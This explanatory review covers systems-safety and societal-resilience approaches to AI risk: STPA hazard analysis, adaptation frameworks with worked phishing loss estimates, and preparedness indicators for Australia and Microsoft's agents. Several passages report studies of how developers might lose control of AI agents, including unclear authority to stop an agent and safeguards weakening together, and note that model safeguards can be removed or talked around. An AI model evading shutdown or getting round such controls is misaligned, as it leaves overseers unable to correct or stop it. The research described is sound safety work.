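A fuller diagram would include the hospital's managers and show how Rasmussen's migration can happen within a single department. If the managers notice that nurses rarely change the proposed category, they may decide that the department needs fewer nurses. The remaining nurses then have less time to examine patients, so they change even fewer categories, which makes the managers' decision seem right.

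The scenarios lead to fairly simple requirements. The screen could show the age of each reading and prompt nurses for a new one after 20 minutes. Nurses could record their own category before they see the assistant's. Hospitals could report every patient whose category rose after a long wait. None of these measures changes the model, and a developer who studied only its accuracy would have little reason to think of them.

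### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, carried out a similar analysis of a real system that a Dutch team was designing to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. They point out that the model could have acceptable accuracy when audited alone, while a doctor who misread an alert or trusted it too much could still make the wrong diagnosis.

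They also found that the doctor and the software could swap places in the diagram. A doctor who is free to ignore the alerts controls the tool, but if the hospital makes its use compulsory, the same software constrains the doctor. Rismani and colleagues also analysed an insulin pump and an image generator. In all three cases they found a kind of scenario that traditional STPA does not usually cover, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what an AI system does faster than anyone adjusts the safeguards.

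Doctors can also trust a system too little. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) lists over-reliance on the software and unwarranted aversion to it as separate hazards. Designers have to balance the two, because a stern warning about errors may correct over-reliance but cause aversion. The analysis excludes data quality and algorithm failures, so a hospital would still need to test the model.

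It is harder to establish whether STPA finds more than a check of the components. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts list each part or step, imagine how it could fail, and score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

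The team applied both methods to an image generator. With each method, they found 22 possible problems in how engineers prepare the training data. Both lists included a filter that was meant to remove foreign languages but also removed new English words, many of which start in marginalised groups. Only the STPA list included the ethics staff sending their filtering requirements to the product team too late. This is an ordinary office failure, and a test of the finished model might reveal the bad images but not why they got through.

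The comparison is encouraging but small. The same researcher led both analyses, so one could easily have influenced the other. The team also presents the lists as illustrations and warns that they would change under different assumptions.

More recent studies have turned to the companies that build frontier models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observed that developers' published safety rules mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The analysis identified some technical causes and some organisational ones. For example, security staff might see that they should shut the agent down but lack the authority to insist when research leaders wanted to finish urgent work. Mylius accepted that another systematic method might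 have found the same causes.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a similar setting, in which a developer uses a coding agent on its own software. They modelled a generic company from public documents and analysed it with STPA and two related methods. In those documents, a company could pause or restrict the agent, but it was unclear who would give the order. Somebody was identified who could temporarily widen the agent's use before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it.

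The STPA part of the study showed how a correct order to stop the agent could come too late to prevent harm. Another part traced how small exceptions, each sensible when granted, could add up until several safeguards had weakened together. Both could happen in a company whose model had passed every test. Carlucci and colleagues note that the missing managers may well exist and the companies may just not have named them. The study is therefore good evidence of how little outsiders can check, but weaker evidence of how any company works.

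### Dobbe's case against the first safety report

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), a system safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that the field's most prominent survey defined its subject too narrowly. The survey, the first International AI Safety Report, was written by 96 experts and published in January 2025. Its glossary defined a "system" as one or more models combined with other components, such as an interface or a content filter, but left out the users and the rules they work under. It defined "safety" mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that these definitions will lead people to look for remedies in the software and overlook others, such as staff training or a ban on certain uses.

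He also says the report confuses safety with reliability, which is how consistently a component does its job. Facial recognition that works perfectly can still help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

The history of accidents supports him. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the airliner differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

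Dobbe's title is less fair to the report's account of harms. As he acknowledges, the report covered job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of markets in a few companies. It also identified system safety as a promising approach, although not in the executive summary. The report was narrow mostly in its remedies, which were mainly technical.

The 2026 edition partly corrects that with a chapter on society's resilience and coverage of the evaluation gap, so Dobbe's complaint about coverage has lost much of its force. He also wanted people to analyse the technical and human sides together, and that complaint holds up better. Safeguards and resilience are in separate chapters, and readers still have to work out how the two affect each other. A survey of the whole field probably couldn't do that for them, since even the triage example needed a particular hospital, product and regulator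 before there was anything to trace.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms and that many safety-critical jobs call for simpler, specialised systems. His argument shows that nobody can declare a model safe for every use, but not that a triage product built on a general-purpose model must be unsafe, because that product has known users and a known setting.

In other cases, nobody is in charge of the system around the model. If anyone can download a model that helps people make weapons, no designer can assign a person to check the model's output before it reaches the user. Restricting the model or its release may then be the most effective control.

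Kroll and colleagues go further than Dobbe and reject questions about risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future systems, which they consider a distraction from how harm arises in real systems. Safety engineering does not require that position, since Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues used its methods to study how a company might lose control of its own AI agents.

### The limits of the method

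Two competent teams can analyse the same system and produce different results. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study and consider it normal for methods that rely on judgement. Rismani and colleagues (2024) recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists.

Language models could produce extra lists with little effort, and Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest scenarios. But such tools bring hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and found that one might, for example, email a report before its errors were resolved.

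The findings also depend heavily on where the analysts draw the boundary of the system. If the analysts in the triage example had included only the hospital, their diagram would have left out the regulator and the missing incident reports. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the company. They left harm to society to a separate, higher-level analysis, because including it would have made their own too diffuse to be useful.

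This choice is especially awkward for general-purpose AI, which has no fixed use. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the image generator in 2024, they found "use of the demo" too vague for them to identify which hazards anyone could control. They narrowed the analysis to an artist making and sharing a particular work, such as a video storyboard. This made the problem manageable, but they learned little about other people who might use the generator.

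The method may be even harder to apply to more advanced AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to classify the ways people might lose control of an AI system. They covered a simple control loop and left more complex arrangements for later, including groups of AI agents and systems with no single controller. They say it is an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more advanced than today's.

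STPA also produces scenarios without estimating how likely they are. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method for systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis. Suppose the triage assistant handles 40,000 patients a year and underrates the urgency of 200 of them (one in 200). If nurses catch nine in ten of these mistakes, 20 patients wait in the wrong queue, and if hurried nurses catch only half, 100 do. An STPA would identify the hurried nurse as a danger, but it would not show which figure was closer to the truth.

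Other methods, such as fault tree analysis, can include such numbers. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a failure through the events that could cause it, and analysts can attach a probability to each step, according to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*. This requires data, which for frontier AI are mostly private or do not exist. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank their hazards, because figures based on public documents would have looked more precise than they were.

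STPA therefore cannot show by itself whether a system is more or less dangerous than its test scores suggest, but it can identify the measurements that would. In the triage example, the hospital most needs to know how often nurses catch the assistant's mistakes on a busy evening, which a user study could measure.

There is some evidence that STPA is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of an online service. They found defects that the company could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done earlier. However, this judgement was made in hindsight, and the service was not an AI model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) found it unclear whether anyone had used STPA in practice to assess the risks of machine learning. Since then, the AI studies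 have mostly been by researchers testing whether the method fits, and none of them shows that it has prevented an accident.

Even an excellent hazard analysis can fail to prevent an accident if the people in charge are free to ignore it. Kroll and colleagues recall that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure. Pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

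## The societal adaptation framework

Hazard analysis works best when someone controls the system. For example, a hospital can redesign its triage screen, and an AI company can decide who has authority to stop an agent. Once a capability has spread to thousands of users, no single organisation controls what happens next, and the people who could reduce the harm are scattered among employers, banks, police forces and governments. The framework of Bernardi and colleagues helps identify what each could do.

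### From a new capability to its impact

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the damage it does into five steps. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI for spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person.

1. **Development.** A company builds a model that can write convincing personal messages.
2. **Diffusion.** The model becomes available to various users, including the criminal.
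3. **Use.** The criminal uses it to write to employees of an arms manufacturer.
4. **Initial harm.** An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the company's files.
5. **Impact.** The criminal sells a weapon design to a foreign state, which copies the weapon or learns how to defeat it, and more people die.

Society can intervene just before any of these steps. Capability-modifying interventions come before development and diffusion. For example, a developer might release the model in stages to a growing number of users. Adaptation comes later and takes three forms.

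Avoidance makes harmful use rarer. The manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the police could catch more of the people who send such messages. Punishment counts as avoidance because the threat of it deters people before the crime. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer could train its staff, flag suspicious messages and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal has got in. The manufacturer might keep false documents on its servers, so that a buyer cannot tell which design works. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account of the framework, suggests insurance or compensation for victims of ordinary financial phishing.

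The chain also covers accidents and AI systems that act without a user, but it fits a deliberate attack best because an attack has a clear moment of success. Bernardi and colleagues accept that the choice of "initial harm" is more arbitrary in an accident. The chain also runs in only one direction, so it has no obvious place for a loop, such as the one between staff cuts and unchecked proposals in the triage example, which an STPA diagram can show.

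### Why controls on the AI are not enough

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for investing in adaptation as well as in controls on the AI itself. The first is that AI keeps getting cheaper to develop. In 2020, the computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By one 2024 estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of capability would have to supervise smaller and smaller companies, and perhaps eventually individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable.

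This argument is weaker for the newest capabilities, which few companies can afford to develop. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that rules aimed only at the most advanced models of the day may remain workable. Such rules could lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. But they would only delay the capability's spread, so their value depends partly on whether anyone uses the delay to prepare.

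Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out, and others work in countries that don't require them. Anyone with a copy of a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and users without a copy can get around them with carefully worded requests. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did when it appeared online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request.

The third reason is that controls on a model restrict good uses along with bad ones. A developer who removes a model's knowledge of virology might frustrate a terrorist, but would also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. When a developer lets anyone download a model, outsiders can study and improve it, but some people have used such models to make sexual images of children. A society better at preventing misuse could allow more of the benefits.

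All three are good reasons to expect some dangerous capabilities to spread whatever developers do. They do not show that society can cope by adapting, because that depends on how much each adaptation measure reduces the harm.

### Adaptation in a risk estimate

Analysts often estimate the risk from crime as an expected loss, meaning the average loss over a year:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

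The three kinds of adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues describe match the three terms of this calculation, although they do not do the calculation themselves. Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers the chance that each one succeeds, and remedy lowers the loss from each success. The following figures for phishing in one country are invented.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss |
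|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $10 million |
| With AI | 30,000 | 3% | $50,000 | $45 million |
| With AI and adaptation | 24,000 | 1% | $25,000 | $6 million |

AI makes phishing messages easier to write and harder to recognise, so criminals send three times as many and succeed more often. Employers, banks and the police then respond. Avoidance alone would cut the loss from $45 million to $36 million, remedy alone to $22.5 million and defence alone to $15 million. Together they would cut it to $6 million, because their effects multiply. None of these responses changes the model's score on a test of phishing ability.

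AI still adds risk even though the final figure is lower than the $10 million lost before AI, because the same measures would also have reduced those earlier losses. If they worked equally well against phishing without AI, those losses would have fallen to about $1.3 million, so the marginal risk from AI would still be about $4.7 million a year. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the measures. And if the loss per successful attack halves only because an insurer pays the other half, society as a whole loses just as much.

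Real estimates are much messier. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack with a similar formula, but split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. They estimated that the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected harm from seven of the nine. Phishing by amateurs had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks.

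They rightly advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI on one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller companies, and the team used language models to simulate experts for the other eight kinds. When the team tried both methods on ransomware, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large. The estimates also leave out how defenders might respond to AI, because the team expected attackers to adopt it faster. They therefore resemble the "With AI" row of the table, and a government deciding whether to rely on adaptation would also need the row below it.

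### Where the sum goes wrong

Multiplying three averages makes most sense for hazards that don't react, such as storms. Criminals and terrorists can study a target's defences and attack a different one. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) raised this objection to the US Department of Homeland Security's use of the same kind of formula to decide what to protect.

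In the phishing example, avoidance removed 6,000 attempts. Suppose the fraudsters replaced them with 6,000 phone calls to companies without extra protection, and each call had a 3% chance of success and caused a $50,000 loss if it succeeded. The calls would add $9 million in losses, raising the total from $6 million to $15 million.

Brown and Cox show how the formula can lead a defender to choose the wrong protection. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. According to the formula, the defender should protect heavily against B, the attackers' better option. But suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work, and try A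 in the 40% of cases where it won't. Protecting heavily against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000.

The numbers in the formula can also depend on each other. For example, a higher success rate may attract more criminals, and the companies that are easiest to fool may have the most to lose. Suppose half of the 30,000 AI-written messages go to careful companies, where 1% succeed and each success costs $10,000. The other half go to careless companies, where 5% succeed and each success costs $90,000. Averaging the two groups still gives a success rate of 3% and a cost of $50,000, so the formula still gives $45 million. The true expected loss is $69 million, because most of the successful attacks hit the companies with the most to lose.

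Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, instead recommends a model in which the defender works out how an attacker would best respond to each possible defence before choosing one. This accounts for attackers who switch targets, but the defender has to know a good deal about what the attackers want and what they can find out.

Frequent small losses and a rare disaster can also have the same average cost. An expected loss of $6 million a year could mean 240 thefts of $25,000 each, or a one-in-1,000 chance in any year of an attack that costs $6 billion. A country can budget for the thefts, but the attack might overwhelm it. Murray and colleagues think damage from cyberattacks probably includes such extremes, which experts find hard to estimate by intuition. They suggest that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed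 a given amount.

Brown and Cox conclude that governments should spend less effort guessing where attackers will strike and more on finding out which investments would make infrastructure most resilient. Their conclusion is persuasive for terrorism, where there are few attacks to learn from and the attackers plan carefully. For frequent crimes such as phishing, the formula is still modestly useful, because anyone who proposes a new measure should be able to explain which of its three numbers the measure will change, and someone else can later check whether it did. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, defend numerical estimates on similar grounds. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage, later losses can prove them wrong, but a prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their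 method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to jobs.

### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle that a society has to repeat because attackers adjust and AI keeps changing.

The framework begins with assessing risks by tracing a particular path to harm and collecting evidence about it. Some evidence, such as the computing power a developer plans to use, is available before the developer trains a model. Capability evaluations and user studies can add more before release, and usage records and incident reports can add more afterwards. Early evidence is especially valuable because it leaves time to act. For example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. Reports of actual harm are harder to interpret because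 AI often contributes to harm less directly than smoking contributes to disease.

The next step is to choose a response. Sometimes the right one does not exist yet, just as airbags did not exist when cars first became common. Researchers then have to compare the options by cost, how well they work and how much they interfere with legitimate uses, ideally in controlled trials.

Finally, somebody has to implement the chosen measures, check whether they work, and expand, change or drop them. Bernardi and colleagues identify three common obstacles. The people who need to act may not understand the problem, the institutions responsible may lack money or skilled staff, and countries may fail to coordinate.

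An employer could complete the cycle for phishing in a few months. It could send mock phishing emails to all its staff, train a randomly chosen half of them, and compare the two halves in a second test. Governments rarely get such quick and clear results. For a disaster that has never happened, they can run drills and study near misses, but they cannot count how many disasters a measure prevented.

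Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to carry out this cycle, though the word usually covers more than adapting. Its meaning has become even looser since they wrote. More than 50 experts gave their views to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, and could not entirely agree on a definition. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) uses causal chains like this one to propose indicators of how prepared a society is.

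### An attack on critical infrastructure

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism, and decisions that people hand over to AI. In the cyberterrorism example, AI helps a small group attack an essential service, such as a country's power grid. State-backed hackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without using AI. A terrorist group might be more willing than a government to launch such an attack because it has less reason to fear retaliation.

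| Step | What happens | Possible adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Terrorists use AI to attack critical infrastructure | **Avoidance:** international agreements to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Initial harm | The attack damages the infrastructure or takes it offline | **Defence:** AI tools that find and fix software flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
| Impact | People die, businesses lose money and national security suffers | **Remedy:** backup power for hospitals; practised repair plans; compensation |

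Bernardi and colleagues offer this list as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that these measures would work. It is still useful because it shows that even a remedy may need years of preparation, just as a hospital has to buy a generator and store fuel long before a power cut.

The generator also works equally well whatever causes the power cut, including a storm or a cyberattack carried out without AI, so a hospital does not need an accurate forecast of AI progress to justify buying one. However, a well-prepared organisation can depend on others that are not. Bengio and colleagues recall that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but delays continued because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

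### Objections to relying on adaptation

The most obvious objection is that society adapts too slowly. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI's spread through critical infrastructure in the United States is outpacing the ability to safeguard against its risks. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) of the International Monetary Fund writes that AI is accelerating the cycle of attack and defence to machine speed.

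Defenders can also use AI to respond faster. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly helped to foil an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage AI companies to give defenders access to their most capable systems, which could find and repair flaws faster than widely available systems could exploit them. This is a good approach where the defence is software, but much less convincing where somebody has to replace old equipment, retrain staff or pass a law. A quick response may also be the wrong one, since Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against harms from AI.

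Some harms, such as deaths, cannot be reversed, however fast the response. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some damage may become permanent if a problem goes unchecked even briefly. For example, sudden large-scale job losses could cause political instability that is harder to address than the unemployment itself. Avoidance and defence can still reduce the risk of such harms, but they have to work the first time, because a society may not get a chance to learn from its mistake. This is a strong reason to control the most dangerous capabilities directly, even if doing so disadvantages some legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues agree that such controls remain crucial.

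Adaptation can also be unfair. The measures in the phishing example prevent $39 million in losses, so they would be well worth spending $15 million a year on. But employers, banks and taxpayers would pay most of that, and the developer might pay nothing. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. The benefits of resilience are also so widely shared that each organisation has a reason to leave the spending to others.

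The UK AI Security Institute has funded projects to protect societal systems with up to £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, but that covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience. By comparison, pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data centre project total $500 billion over four years. Donations also let donors decide which harms deserve attention.

Laws that made developers liable for more of the damage would tie what they pay more closely to the risks they create. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) proposes a way to measure what companies do to prepare society for AI agents, which could at least expose those that do very little. Neither approach fully resolves the complaint about consent. A pensioner who now has to wonder whether every call from a grandchild is genuine never agreed to that burden, and a payment from an AI company would not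 remove it.

Developers may also use the promise of adaptation to excuse careless releases. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences. Brown and Cox saw the same problem in American terrorism insurance. After the September 2001 attacks, the government adopted a scheme that protected infrastructure owners from losses, which gave them less reason to invest in their own security.

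Bernardi and colleagues anticipated this. Their main worry about their paper was that people might read it as a call to put less effort into controlling AI, and they state that successful adaptation should not free developers to make risky decisions. A warning like that is easy to ignore, so a regulator would need a firmer rule, such as counting only the defences that already work on the day of release. In the phishing example, if a developer released its model two years before the defences were ready, victims would lose $45 million a year instead of $6 million, or $78 million more in total. A developer that had let anyone download the model could not take it back when the defences turned out to be late.

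## Measuring how prepared a society is

To count only the defences that already work on the day of release, a regulator would have to find out which ones do. Nobody can inspect every hospital and power company, so assessors rely on indicators. An indicator is something easy to count, such as hospital beds, that stands in for something harder to observe, such as a country's ability to treat thousands of poisoned people at once. Disaster planners have long used indicators to judge how well a town would withstand a flood or an earthquake. Milan Gandhi, Peter Cihon, Owen Larter and Rebecca Anselmetti adapted the approach to AI in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025).

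### Vulnerability, coping and adaptive capacity

Gandhi and colleagues sort their indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as poverty or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources and systems that help a society absorb a shock, respond to it and recover in the immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that make harm less likely or less severe over the medium to long term. These include changes that reshape a whole system, such as using AI to find and repair flaws across a government's computers.

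Assessors choose indicators for one kind of risk at a time. The prototype covers two, and these are some of its indicators:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of businesses that have suffered an incident | Hospital beds per person; activity of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals; how widely organisations install software fixes | Medical stockpiles; training for first responders |
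| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future security staff; security rules for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term plans for health emergencies |

Some vulnerability indicators apply to both risks, such as national income and tax revenue as a share of GDP, which is a rough sign of how much a state can get done.

Vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. A shortage of hospital beds counts as vulnerability and a shortage of emergency crews as weak coping capacity, but both would harm a city in much the same way during a mass poisoning. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response, which would have separated the two groups cleanly, but they decided it would be too difficult to measure. They also considered covering loss of control over AI, but left it out because researchers had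 not yet defined the problem well enough to say what a prepared country would look like.

A government could use the framework's results to decide where to spend money. A developer could use them to set its safeguards, for example by making a model refuse more requests where defences against cyberattacks are weak, and by giving the risk lower priority where they are strong.

The suggestion to developers has a problem, because a criminal in a well-defended country can attack a hospital in a poorly defended one. If a developer relaxed its safeguards for users in Australia, it would put everyone those users could reach at risk. National scores make more sense for harms that stay close to the user, or for deciding which countries' defenders need help first.

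### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. They used government publications, academic studies and international indices. Many of the health figures came from the 2021 edition of the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics and publishes the components of each score. They found no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail.

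Australia did well on many of the health measures. It ranked second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting, and its infant mortality was below the OECD average. But it had 2.5 hospital beds for every 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. One source described its stockpiles of medical countermeasures as "generally too small". In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, only two had trained for a chemical or biological emergency in the previous year.

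The cyber data were harder to reconcile. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Australia in the top tier ("role-modelling") of its cybersecurity index. Yet Australia's signals intelligence agency reported that only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Both can be true if the index mainly rewards good laws and strategies, since most departments may not follow them. An assessor who checked only the international ranking would have thought Australia was much better prepared.

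From all this, Gandhi and colleagues identified four areas where Australia could improve:

- stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies
- screening of chemical and biological purchases, and training for attacks
- security practices across government
- the capacity of the cybersecurity workforce

The list is sensible, but it would have been much the same without any mention of AI. The trial did not examine any particular model, so it could not change the assessment of one.

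The prototype also missed the dependence of many Australian organisations on the same foreign supplier, a weakness that Gandhi and colleagues describe in their background material. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, causing more than A$1 billion in losses. The prototype doesn't capture this shared dependence because it measures reliance on digital services by how many people use the internet and online banking.

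### Why Australia got no overall score

Because the exercise was exploratory, Gandhi and colleagues did not try to combine the figures into a score or a label such as "high readiness". Their main practical difficulty was the lack of a baseline. They had not defined how resilient a country ought to be or collected the same data for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which compare countries only with each other, so a country could rank highly without being well prepared.

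Recent data were also hard to find, and some entries were weak evidence. The count of cybersecurity professionals was a count of software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and most of these developers probably do not work in security. "CLAUDE", apparently Anthropic's chatbot, gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents a B-minus against a NATO standard, and another assessor would struggle to check that grade.

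Even with perfect data, someone must decide how much each indicator should count, which Gandhi and colleagues describe as a general problem for frameworks of this kind. In the Australian data, for example, 15% of government bodies met the required practices, while 70% of businesses reported taking some preventive measures against cyber threats. If both figures count equally, their average is 42.5%. If the government figure counts three times as much, the average falls to about 29%, and if the business figure does, it rises to about 56%. A reader shown only the result could conclude from the same data that Australia was either badly exposed or more than halfway prepared.

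### What a company adds or takes away

A country's preparedness also depends on what companies sell there. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Catherine Simons, Alexander Saeri, Peter Slattery and Neil Thompson extended the framework to companies. They ask how a developer's decisions change society, which Gandhi and colleagues had treated as the setting for those decisions.

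They focus on companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not those companies also train the models. A company that puts agents into thousands of payroll departments decides how much the agents may do without approval and how easily a person can stop them. Employees who never chose the product may go unpaid if it fails.

There are 16 indicators, most of them drawn from recommendations that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, had marked as high priorities:

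| Capacity | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How widely and in what critical settings the company deploys agents; how much they may do without approval; whether the company presents them as workers; limits on their use |
| Coping capacity | Means of halting an agent; logs of its behaviour; human review of high-risk decisions; repair of harm or compensation for it |
| Adaptive capacity | A verifiable identity for each agent; public reporting of incidents; rewards for outsiders who find faults; risk thresholds; capability evaluations; red-teaming by outsiders; AI tools for defenders; controls for customers |

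Simons and colleagues include the indicator about workers because the way a company describes its agents affects how people assign trust and responsibility. Staff who think of an agent as a colleague may check its work less carefully and be less sure who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

They tried the indicators on Microsoft, which sells agents to companies and governments on a large scale and publishes an unusual amount about them. They reasoned that any gaps would be more informative in a company that publishes so much. They collected 21 public documents, searched them for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant excerpts.

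Microsoft's documents were strongest on safety work that also supports its product strategy, such as giving agents identities, evaluating their capabilities and selling security tools. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money or expose it to blame, such as reporting incidents or compensating people harmed by an agent.

Microsoft uses risk thresholds to rank certain dangerous capabilities from low to critical, and the critical level includes fully automating AI research and development. The company does not rule out deploying a model that reaches that level, but promises further review and mitigations. Microsoft also talks of "digital workers" and of agents that employees can "hire", language that the Berkeley recommendations advise against.

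Keyword counts alone would have been misleading. The indicator for repairing harm had 15 matches, one of the highest totals, but "remediation" in these documents usually meant fixing a security problem. Reading the excerpts corrected for this but left room for error. For example, Simons and colleagues write in their discussion that the documents did not cover rapid intervention, although their own table lists checks that can stop a running agent from taking risky actions. They have not yet tested whether other people would code the same excerpts the same way.

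### Judging a company by what it publishes

Simons and colleagues caution that a commitment missing from the documents may still exist, and that one that appears may never have been carried out. They nevertheless assume that a measure Microsoft does not mention is less likely to exist than one it does. This assumption is reasonable for measures a company would want to advertise, such as a reward for finding faults, but less safe for security arrangements it might prefer to hide from attackers.

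Companies are also hard to compare from published documents. Microsoft's enthusiasm about the reach of its agents counts as evidence that it makes society more vulnerable, but a rival with equally widespread agents could avoid leaving such evidence by not mentioning them. Until companies have to disclose the same facts, a ranking would partly measure how much they choose to disclose.

A study of one company cannot show how an industry behaves. Simons and colleagues expect firms with similar incentives to have similar gaps, which is plausible, and they intend their method to be used for comparisons that could test this. Until such comparisons are made, the Microsoft study is useful mainly as a list of questions that a customer or regulator could ask the company.

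### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The resilience chapter of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups measures by what they do before, during and after a shock, such as a ransomware attack on a hospital.

- **Resist:** staff need a second proof of identity to log in, so a stolen password is not enough.
- **Absorb:** the hospital has divided its network into sections, which keeps the infection from spreading while backup systems support the wards.
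- **Recover:** technicians rebuild the records from copies stored offline, so the hospital does not have to pay.
- **Adapt:** the hospital reports the attack to a national body, and other hospitals change their systems.

The scheme also works for slower harms. If AI displaced many workers, unemployment insurance would help absorb the shock, and retraining would help people recover.

"Adaptation" here is one function out of four. For Bernardi and colleagues it is the whole programme, from deterring criminals to compensating victims. Gandhi and colleagues use "adaptive capacity" for long-term measures, including many that Bengio and colleagues would call resistance. If one applies each set of definitions to the hospital, the same measure can end up with three different labels:

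| Measure | Bernardi and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity at login | Defence | Adaptive capacity | Resist |
| Restoring records from offline copies | Remedy | Coping capacity | Recover |
| Reporting attacks to a national body | Defence | Coping capacity | Adapt |

No set of labels is wrong, but the choice of labels affects how preparedness is measured. A country could report progress on "adaptation" under one scheme and none under another for the same work. Businesses use the terms even more loosely. Woollaston reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. Backup specialists use the term for restoring a system after an agent deletes something, while security teams use it for treating each agent as a new kind of identity.

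Few of these measures have been tested against AI, and Bengio and colleagues find them unevenly developed. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. The chapter's examples come from hazards that did not involve AI.

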